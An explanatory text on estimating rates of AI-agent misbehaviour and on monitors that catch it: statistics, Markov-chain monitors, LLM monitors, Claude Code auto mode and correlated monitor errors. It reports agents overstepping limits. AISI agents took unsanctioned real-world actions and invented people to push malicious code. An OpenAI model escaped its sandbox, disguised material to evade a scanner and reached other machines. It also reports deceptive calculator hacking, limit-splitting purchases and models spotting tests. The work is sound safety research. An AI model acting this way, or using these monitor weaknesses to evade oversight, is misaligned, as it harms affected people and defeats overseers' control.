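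### Estimating a rate from trials

The simplest way to estimate a rate is to run the agent many times and count. A count of zero is weaker evidence than it looks. If an action has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

upper limit on p ≈ 3/n

If nobody sees a case in 10,000 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300 in a million uses. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The rule assumes that reviewers notice every case. If they notice only 80%, the limit rises to 3.75 in 10,000.

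When a behaviour has been observed in some runs, its true rate could be higher or lower than the observed rate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) obtained such a count unintentionally in July 2026, while comparing two simulated computer networks. In 122 runs, agents built on seven models tried to break into the networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

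Ten out of 122 is 8.2%. A standard 95% interval, the Wilson interval, contains every rate p that satisfies

|10/122 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/122)

This gives a range from 4.5% to 14.4%, provided that the runs were independent and had the same underlying rate. Neither condition holds. The models differed a great deal:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
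| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% to 8% |

The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. If this dependence made the 122 runs equivalent to only 61 independent runs, the overall interval would widen to between 3.6% and 17.8%. The dependence also makes the intervals in the table too narrow.

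Even a perfect interval would apply only to the test conditions. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It hadn't told them to stay off the internet or to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its scope. But some agents misbehaved even when they had the information they needed. AISI writes that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

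A small test can easily miss a common problem. If the problem occurs in 8.2% of runs, an evaluator who made only ten independent runs would have a 43% chance of not seeing it.

### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

Counting treats every harmless trial alike, although the model may have come much closer to misbehaving in some than in others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this difference to forecast behaviour that no trial has produced. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. They can estimate it by sampling hundreds of answers or, if the unwanted answer is a fixed piece of text, calculate it from the model's token probabilities without sampling.

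Much of the risk after release comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that in many cases it roughly follows

ln(−ln Q(n)) = c − k × ln n

where c and k are constants. Every tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies −ln Q by the same factor. Suppose that the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1% and the worst in 1,000 has one of 1%. Then −ln Q has gone from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of two thirds. Another factor of two thirds gives 3.1, or a probability of 4.6%, for the worst query in 10,000. For the worst in 100,000, the forecast is 13%. In practice, the researchers fit the line to the ten highest values in the test set.

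The main experiments tested four Claude models, two of them without safety training, with queries about how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The new method used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some misses were much larger, and the typical error, averaged on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test queries had a typical error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

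The errors were smaller where the probabilities were high enough to matter in practice. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. Their predictions of the worst probability were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. They also correctly predicted 75% of the time whether at least one query would draw out the information more than half the time.

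A further experiment, closer to the behaviour of agents, used 100,000 sets of instructions for different assistants, such as a sales or medical one. Each assistant answered multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts were needed where no assistant in the test set favoured the bad option. In those cases, the forecast of the highest probability any assistant would give that option was off by 14 percentage points on average, and the forecast of how many assistants would favour it was typically off by a factor of 11. A model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do with real tools.

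The method assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the later ones. Jones and colleagues didn't test cases where this assumption fails, and they note that people trying to misuse a model will adapt their queries to it. Compute is another obstacle for agents. Sampling a short answer 100 times takes little compute, but running a several-hour agent task 100 times takes a lot, and the method requires this for many tasks.

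### Simulating a release with past conversations

One way to get representative test queries is to reuse real ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Its researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying information removed, and cut each one off after a user message. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and another model checks it for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast. After the release, the researchers run the same checks on real traffic to measure how far off the forecast was.

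They tested the method on releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the forecasting software after the model's release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's older test, which used prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 of the 13 right.

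The method did less well against the simple forecast that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. Williams and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that their method would beat this forecast, but the results did not support it. Simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by at least half but only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Simulation is thus most useful when rates are about to change a lot, but a developer doesn't know beforehand when that will happen.

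The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The researchers then had GPT-5.4 redo its own real conversations in the simulator. Most of the large errors remained, so they came from differences between the simulator and the real product, not from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

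That result matters for agents, whose behaviour depends even more on what their tools return. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a language model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the model the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to some services. They then asked another model to tell a real session from a simulated one. Without any of these resources, the simulated session passed as the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it passed 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

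Simulated sessions can look real and still show the wrong rate of misbehaviour. When GPT-5.4 redid its own sessions, the rates were similar to the real ones, which is encouraging. Forecasting a new model is harder, because it may take actions that have no recorded response in the old sessions to copy.

Simulation also can't show much about very rare events. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues propose sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, but that requires knowing which conversations are risky.

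### Kinds of action nobody has listed

A developer needs a description of an action to estimate how often it will occur. To find actions that no one has described yet, the developer can collect a large sample of realistic behaviour and search it for anything odd. Williams and colleagues ran an automated search like this on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, the first model to use calculator hacking. The search found the behaviour, so OpenAI would have learned of it before the release if it had run the search then. But the search was retrospective, and it is a single example of a fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 conversations, and their search of the real traffic found none.

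Statistics can also give a rough idea of how much is missing from a list. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published an estimate that he credited to Alan Turing:

chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ cases seen so far

If reviewers have sorted 500 odd actions into kinds, and 20 kinds occurred only once, there is about a 4% chance that the next odd action will be of a new kind. A list on which every kind has appeared many times is probably close to complete for that setting. The estimate doesn't show what the missing kinds are or how harmful they would be. It also assumes that reviewers recognise odd actions and that future cases come from the same source as past ones. A sample of agents working alone would violate the second assumption if the agents later worked together, as those that broke into Hugging Face did.

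### Forecasting a running agent

A monitor is any program, model or person that watches an agent and raises alerts. It can update the odds that a run will go wrong while the run is in progress, whereas a rate can't identify which run will. SMARLA, which Zolfagharian and colleagues introduced in 2023 for simpler reinforcement-learning agents, is an early example. It grouped similar states and trained a classifier on these groups to estimate whether an episode would end in a safety violation. In small control tasks and games, it could predict violations about halfway through the episode.

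Two newer monitors for language-model agents use an absorbing Markov chain, which is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them, where some states are final. For an agent that handles office files, the states might be "no sensitive data read", "sensitive data read", "violation" and "finished", and the last two are final.

| From | Stay | Read sensitive data | Violation | Finish |
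|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sensitive data read | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Sensitive data read | 0.8 | – | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Write v for the chance that an agent which has read sensitive data will eventually commit a violation. On the next step it either does so, with probability 0.05, or stays where it is, with probability 0.8, and faces the same chance v again. So

v = 0.05 + 0.8v, which gives v = 0.05/0.2 = 1/4

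Write u for the chance from the start. The agent can reach a violation only by reading sensitive data first:

u = 0.7u + 0.2 × 1/4, which gives u = 0.05/0.3 = 1/6

So the risk rises from 17% to 25% when the agent opens a sensitive file. A monitor can also calculate the risk over a limited number of steps. For the next five steps, the risk is 6% at the start and 17% after the agent reads the file. All these figures can be calculated in advance, so during the run the monitor only has to look up the risk for the agent's current state.

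#### Where the chain goes wrong

The calculation assumes that what happens next depends only on the listed state. Suppose that a third of the agents that read sensitive data also have permission to send email. On each step, these agents commit a violation with probability 0.15 and finish with probability 0.05. The others can't send anything, so they never commit a violation, and they finish with probability 0.2. Both groups stay in the state with probability 0.8.

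The averages over both groups match the table exactly, so the chain predicts a risk of 25% for every agent. The real risk is 75% for agents with email and zero for the rest. A monitor set to alert at a predicted risk of 50% would never alert. Collecting more records or checking whether earlier states improve the prediction wouldn't help, because the recorded states don't distinguish the two groups. Somebody has to realise that email matters and add it to the list of states.

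#### ProbGuard

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor from the group behind the AgentSpec rules. An expert lists safety-relevant yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. The program estimates the probability of each move between states by counting moves in recorded runs. It adds one to every possible move's count so that unseen moves don't get a probability of zero. During a run, it intervenes if the predicted chance of staying safe falls below a threshold.

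The researchers tested ProbGuard on a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini, with 30 recorded runs per task. ProbGuard either stopped the robot or warned it and let it continue.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
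| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the robot at a threshold of 0.9 prevented nearly all unsafe runs but also most of the successful ones, so the forecasts can't have separated the two very well at that threshold. Warning the robot gave a much better balance because a false alarm didn't end the task. But a warning only works if the language model acts on it, so it is a weaker safeguard than a stop.

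Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. The monitor warned of the violation in advance in all seven scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3, which caused no false alarms on safe drives, the warning came 15.8 seconds ahead in the best case but only 0.01 seconds ahead in the worst. At 0.7, the earliest warning came 38.7 seconds ahead, but the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive.

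ProbGuard has a mathematical guarantee that, given enough recorded runs, the learned chain's predictions are close to the true ones. The household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs, so the experiments with 30 runs have no such guarantee. The researchers also acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover a list of states that leaves out something important, as in the email example.

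#### SafetyDrift

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) applies the same idea to office and programming tasks. Each state records the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules assign each state one of five levels, from "safe" to "violated". Dhodapkar and Pishori ran Claude Sonnet 357 times across 40 tasks in a simulated environment, using 285 runs to estimate the chain and 72 to test it.

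The monitor flagged 94.7% of real cases (its recall) and 11.8% of harmless cases (its false-positive rate). On average, it raised the alert 3.7 steps before the violation. A language model that judged each step separately had a recall of 52.6% and a false-positive rate of 38.2%.

Those results look less impressive next to the violation rates for each type of task. Agents committed violations in all 100 research and communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but in only 4 of 90 system-administration runs and 2 of 67 debugging runs. Flagging every research and communication run and every data-handling run, without watching any agent, would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%). The monitor uses a separate chain for each type of task, so most of its success could come from the task type alone. It clearly adds information about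 timing, because it raises the alert only after the agent has done something risky.

The definition of a violation also inflates the rates. The rules count any irreversible network action after the agent reads sensitive data, whatever the agent sent. Dhodapkar and Pishori point out that some of the emails counted as leaks may have had the private details properly removed. An agent asked to read customer records and email a summary may be unable to do so without triggering the rule.

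Dhodapkar and Pishori claim that every agent will eventually commit a violation if nobody supervises it. This follows because their chain, unlike the office example above, has no "finished" state. An agent can leave the lower levels only by moving up, so given unlimited time it always reaches the top. If the office agent could never finish, its risk would also be 100% instead of 1 in 6. They caution that real agents complete their tasks and stop, so the useful figure is the risk over a limited number of steps.

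They also tested whether the next level depends only on the current one, and a statistical test rejected that assumption. A chain that uses only the current level predicted the next one correctly 75.3% of the time. Adding the previous level raised this to 81.6%, and adding the one before that raised it to 83.6%. On the 72 test runs, though, a monitor that also used the previous level caught the same share of violations, with the same share of false alarms, as one that used only the current level. This is what one would expect if the monitor's performance depends mostly on the type of task.

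### Whether larger models become more predictable

If more capable models made the same mistakes every time, a few repeated trials would be enough to predict them. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models' mistakes are. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, such as always picking the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes. "Error-incoherence" is variance's share of the total error. It is 0 when the model always fails in the same way and 1 when its failures have no consistent pattern.

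The tests covered science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk, with Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models failed more consistently on easy questions but slightly less consistently on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

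Critics doubt that the measurements support this conclusion. One reply, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects to using variance's share of the error. A model with tiny variance and even tinier bias counts as highly incoherent although it almost never fails. The programming tasks show how this can happen. If an agent passes a software test with probability q, the study's definitions give

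error = 1 − q, bias² = (1 − q)², variance = q(1 − q)

Incoherence is variance divided by error, which here equals q, the agent's success rate. An agent that fails this test nine times in ten has an incoherence of 0.1, and one that fails one time in ten has an incoherence of 0.9, so the score rises simply because the agent got better. Variance is more useful for predicting a single attempt. It is 0.09 for both agents, so their next results are equally hard to predict.

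*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle whether the paper's conclusion is right. The main comparison sorts questions by how long models reason about them, and Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this also sorts them by difficulty. Their best answer is a second comparison, which splits attempts at the same question into longer and shorter ones. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts varied more. This is evidence of a link between length and inconsistency that doesn't come from the choice of questions, but it doesn't show that length is the cause. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the observation but argues that "incoherence" combines failures with different causes and remedies.

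Another objection is that AI companies are working hard to build agents that pursue difficult goals coherently over long periods. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers on the study, replied that companies are reducing total error but make little effort to control how it divides into bias and variance.

The incidents of July 2026 weigh against predicting that agents will generally fail incoherently. AISI's agents and those that attacked Hugging Face kept working towards a goal for days, and some adapted their plans when people or software got in the way. The study measured older models on tasks with a correct answer and, its researchers believe, no serious flaws in the reward. They warn that if the training reward is badly specified, the consistent part of the error could become the larger part. Impossible tasks and rewarded shortcuts are examples of such flaws.

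The finding that longer runs vary more is probably the most useful one for prediction. It suggests that a developer should repeat long tasks more often than short ones to get an equally good forecast. Averaging many attempts can reduce the variance of a written answer, but it doesn't work for actions an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

### When a forecast stops applying

Every method above learns from past behaviour, so it can fail when the agent or its surroundings change. The clearest case is further training, after which a trick that was too rare to find in one version can become common. An upper limit from the rule of three therefore applies only to the version tested. Rates also change while a model's name stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between that model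 and the next. Changes to OpenAI's instructions to the model may explain part of this variation.

A new tool lets an agent take actions that earlier trials couldn't contain. If the office agent gets access to a payment system, its chain has no state for a mistaken payment, so it assigns that event zero probability. Greater skill with an old tool can also lead to actions that earlier trials didn't contain. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and concluded after the incident that it hadn't revisited that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

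A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden action in 1 of every 100 real uses but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of tests. In 10,000 trials, it would take the action about once, compared with about 100 times in 10,000 real uses, so the developer would underestimate the rate a hundredfold. More trials of the same kind would reduce the random error in the estimate but not this bias.

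Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether records came from tests or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records in every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Replaying real conversations therefore removes most of the clues, at least for chat. A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it while working. GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in its reasoning in 26.8% of cases in a set of tests for scheming, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. AISI still doesn't know how far its agents believed that the people they were deceiving were part of a fictional exercise.

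## Detecting exploratory actions from what the agent does

A forecast can go out of date without anyone noticing, so developers also monitor the states an agent reaches, the commands it runs and the output it produces.

### Scoring how unusual a state is

For a small agent, a developer can record many normal runs, fit a statistical model to them and score each new state by its distance from the normal ones. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance. Let x be the list of numbers that describes the current state and μ the average of those lists over the normal runs. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Then

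d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

For a single number, d is how many standard deviations it lies from its average. For several numbers, the formula also accounts for which combinations are normal. Suppose a landing craft usually tilts in the direction it is moving, so that tilt and sideways speed have a correlation of 0.9. If tilt and speed are both two standard deviations above average, the distance is 2.1. If the speed is two standard deviations above average and the tilt is two below, the distance is 8.9.

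The monitor raises an alert when the distance exceeds a threshold, which developers often set from normal runs. If they choose the value that 5% of normal steps exceed, a normal run of 500 steps will produce about 25 false alerts. The method also works for robots with cameras, once a neural network has condensed the images. *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (2025) applies the same formula to a rice-scooping robot, with each observation represented by 1,056 numbers.

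A detector that uses the distance between states as its score can miss a fault that changes how the agent moves from one state to the next. For example, a robot with a failing motor may pass only through ordinary states, even though these aren't the states its commands should lead to. Other detectors therefore learn to predict the next state from the current state and action, and use the prediction error as the score.

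*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander with nine kinds of fault, such as noisy sensors and a stuck engine control. The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random step after the fault scores higher than a random step from the same stretch of a fault-free run, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over the nine faults. The longest possible delay was 334 steps.

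| Detector | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% recall | Delay before the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 38% | 272 steps |
| Patterns in recent states | 0.839 | 38% | 49 steps |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 109 steps |

The detector with the best AUROC was very slow to raise an alert because its threshold was the highest score from a set of normal runs. AUROC also varied greatly between faults. The best detector for noisy sensors reached 0.999, but no detector exceeded 0.636 on a fault that changed the craft's movement only when it fired its main engine.

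*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by the same researchers, tested 15 detectors in six environments. The best average AUROC was 0.958, compared with 0.827 for the Mahalanobis distance. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the main comparison used only four faults and left out the two that had been hardest to detect on the lander.

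### New behaviour and harmful behaviour

Both benchmarks test for faults in the agent's sensors, controls or surroundings, not for the agent's own decision to explore. In the second study, some agents took 5% of their actions at random during evaluation, and the researchers didn't count those actions as faults.

An agent's own exploration is harder to judge because it is novel by design. The epsilon-greedy agent described earlier took about 750 non-greedy actions in 10,000 steps, of which 12.5 were harmful. If a detector flagged exactly those non-greedy actions, only 1.7% of its alerts would involve harm. Changing the threshold wouldn't help if the harmful actions were no more unusual than the harmless ones. The conflict is even more direct with a curiosity bonus such as random network distillation, whose prediction error is itself a novelty score. A monitor using that score would raise an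 alert whenever the agent did what its reward encouraged.

A novelty score can also miss harmful behaviour that has become common. If training has led the agent to use a reward hack often, and the developer then records "normal" runs from that agent, those runs will include the hack.

To tell a useful trial from a harmful one, a monitor has to check what the action does and whether anyone permitted it. Developers often use another language model as the monitor for language-model agents.

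### A language model as the monitor

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu et al., 2026) uses a basic version of this arrangement. The monitor receives the task and the agent's answer or trajectory, and must decide whether the agent misbehaved. It answers only yes or no in one format, and in the other it must also quote its evidence for any yes, which gives a human reviewer a place to start.

If the monitor answers yes or no, a yes can trigger an alert directly. A developer who wants to adjust the monitor's sensitivity can instead ask it for a suspicion score, such as 0 to 100, and set the alert threshold so that, for example, only 1% of the trajectories that people have already found harmless score above it.

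Yang and colleagues tested 22 models on 1,505 pairs of examples, each with a harmful and a harmless response to the same request. Across most of the models, those that missed fewer harmful responses also raised more false alarms, and open models missed more than proprietary ones. They then trained a small open model on 153,581 further examples, but it improved mostly on misbehaviour similar to that in the training data. This is a serious limitation for monitoring exploration, since an exploring agent may find a method that no training example contains.

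#### Reviewing commands in Claude Code

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that many programmers can use. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, normally asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 93% of these requests and tend to stop reading them closely. In auto mode, another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews the agent's actions instead. It reviews most commands and web requests, but not file reads or edits to files inside the project.

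The monitor sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the exact commands the agent is trying to run. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the monitor to approve an action. It also removes tool results, because a web page or file may contain instructions planted by an attacker. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the monitor can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and results made the monitor worse at catching unauthorised actions, although in other settings monitors catch more when they can read an agent's reasoning.

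The monitor is instructed to work out what the command would really do, compare it with more than 20 rules and a list of exceptions, and decide whether the user authorised it. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, which is exploration in the strict sense, an agent hit a login error and began searching settings and configuration files for other access keys. The monitor should block this because those keys may be meant for a different task. When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and prompts a person to take over.

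On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the miss rate is about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

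Simpler programs can do better than a language model at finding a known problem. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested ways to detect agents that falsely claimed to have completed a task. For the same amount of human review, classifiers based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many of these cases as the best language model. But these classifiers need labelled examples, so they are less suited to finding tricks that nobody has seen before.

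### Single actions and whole trajectories

Suppose a company lets its purchasing agent spend up to £500 per order and requires a manager's approval for anything larger. The agent tries to order £900 worth of chairs, and the purchasing system rejects the order. The agent then places two separate £450 orders for chairs.

Each of the two smaller orders is within the limit, so a monitor that checks them separately will allow both, even though together they get round the rule. A monitor that reads the whole trajectory can use the earlier rejected order to infer why the agent split it. The same two orders might be acceptable if different departments had requested them, and only the record of earlier steps would show that. Dhodapkar and Pishori call this kind of problem "safety drift" and point out that a monitor can't detect it by evaluating each step independently.

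A review of the complete trajectory may come too late, since the supplier may already have shipped the chairs. *PASTABench* (2026) is a set of 1,139 trajectories meant to test whether monitors can recognise a growing risk before harm occurs. One way to recognise the risk early is to review the record so far after every new action.

Reviewing more actions also creates more chances for a false alarm. At Anthropic's false-positive rate of 0.4% per action, 55% of harmless sessions with 200 reviewed actions would contain at least one wrong block, if the errors were independent. Keeping that share to 1% would require a rate of about 0.005% per action. These errors are tolerable in Anthropic's system because the agent usually needs only one retry after a wrong block, but a system that stopped the whole session each time would be much harder to use.

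*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found a similar problem when models checked written reasoning step by step and rejected the whole text if they flagged any step. The strongest monitor correctly accepted 96.7% of the sound texts, and the weakest accepted only 17.8%.

A monitor that works well on short sessions can also fail on long ones. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven monitors were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones. Their results on short sessions did not predict this drop, so a developer has to test a monitor on sessions as long as those it will read in use.

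#### Whether the alert comes in time

A monitor can have high recall over whole trajectories even when many of its alerts have nothing to do with the violation. To address this, *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) marks the step at which each misbehaving agent first went wrong. A monitor with 847 text-matching rules flagged 86% of the trajectories that contained a violation, but more than three quarters of its alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong.

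Only 23% of the monitor's detections came at the violation or within three steps after it, about the same as for alerts at random times (24%). For detectors that judged what the actions meant, the share was about four times as high. Language models generated the trajectories from 127 incident patterns. The researchers acknowledge that the trajectories are cleaner than real logs, so the exact rates may not hold for real agents.

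### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company moved from checking single actions to checking whole trajectories. OpenAI had given some of its staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model then misbehaved in ways the company's pre-deployment tests hadn't captured.

In one case, the model was working on a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post the results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but it followed the competition's own instructions to submit them publicly on GitHub. Its sandbox was supposed to prevent this. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and published the results. Earlier models had given up when they met the restriction.

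In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its task. When a security scanner blocked it, it disguised the blocked material and carried on. It wrote in both its messages and its reasoning that it was doing this to get past the scanner. As with the two chair orders, each step could look acceptable on its own.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained the model to remember them better. A new monitor checks the trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false.

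To check the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that all those they missed were low severity. OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases or the share caught. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, so the replay wasn't an exact comparison. After restoring limited access, the company saw no serious circumvention for several weeks. But OpenAI had retrained the model as well as adding the monitor, so the improvement can't be credited to the monitor alone.

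One of the missed actions was clearly exploratory. When a computing resource disappeared, the model began connecting to other machines assigned to the same employee. It also tried, unsuccessfully, to reach machines belonging to other employees. OpenAI rated this as low severity, and it apparently did no damage. But the agents that built the first message board in May had also begun by looking for something missing, so the severity of one such search may be a poor predictor of what the next will lead to.

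OpenAI published this account on 20 July, a week after the Hugging Face intrusion. The intrusion happened during tests that OpenAI ran without monitoring the agents' reasoning, so a better monitor would have made no difference.

### The arithmetic of rare cases

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alerts when real cases are rare. Suppose a developer reviews a million trajectories, of which 100 contain a harmful exploratory action. The monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Then

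true alerts = 100 × 0.9 = 90

false alerts = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Fewer than 1 in 100 alerts are true. If a person needs ten minutes to check each one, checking them all will take about 1,680 hours. Benchmarks can hide this problem because violations are much more common in them. In the main StepShield test set, 8.1% of trajectories contain a violation, and at that rate 89% of the same monitor's alerts would be true.

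The developer can send every alert to a second monitor and involve a person only if that monitor also flags the trajectory. If the second monitor is equally good and its errors are independent of the first's, it keeps 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones. The developer could instead raise an alert when either monitor flags a trajectory, which catches more cases but roughly doubles the false alarms.

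| Arrangement | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Both must flag | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Either can flag | 99 | 19,898 | 0.5% |

Requiring agreement cuts the checking time to about 30 hours and loses nine real cases. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed case does.

Anthropic's auto mode uses two stages in this way. The first gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to err on the side of blocking. It flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of the 52 unauthorised ones. The second rechecks the actions the first flagged, and reasons before answering. This lowers the false-positive rate to 0.4% but raises the miss rate to 17%. The stages aren't independent, since both use the same model and almost the same instructions. The second still removes about 95% of the false alarms, probably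 because many of them came from the first stage's deliberate caution and lack of reasoning.

### When monitors share errors

Two monitors that make the same mistakes remove fewer false alarms than the table suggests. If each has a false-positive rate of p, and their false alarms have a correlation of ρ, then

chance that both flag a harmless trajectory = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

With p at 1% and no correlation, this is 0.01%, which gives the 100 false alerts in the table. A correlation of 0.2 raises it to 0.208%, or about 2,080 false alerts. If the correlation is the same on the real cases, both monitors would flag 83 of them, and just under 4% of the alerts would be true.

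Language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Replacing both monitors with more accurate models may therefore reduce their errors but make the remaining ones overlap more.

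Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much evidence as

k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.206 among ten models that judged which of two answers was better, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. Using different model families, prompts or training runs didn't eliminate the shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.391, and nine models were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even a different kind of automated judge made mistakes in the same places as language models, so using one after the other brought little benefit.

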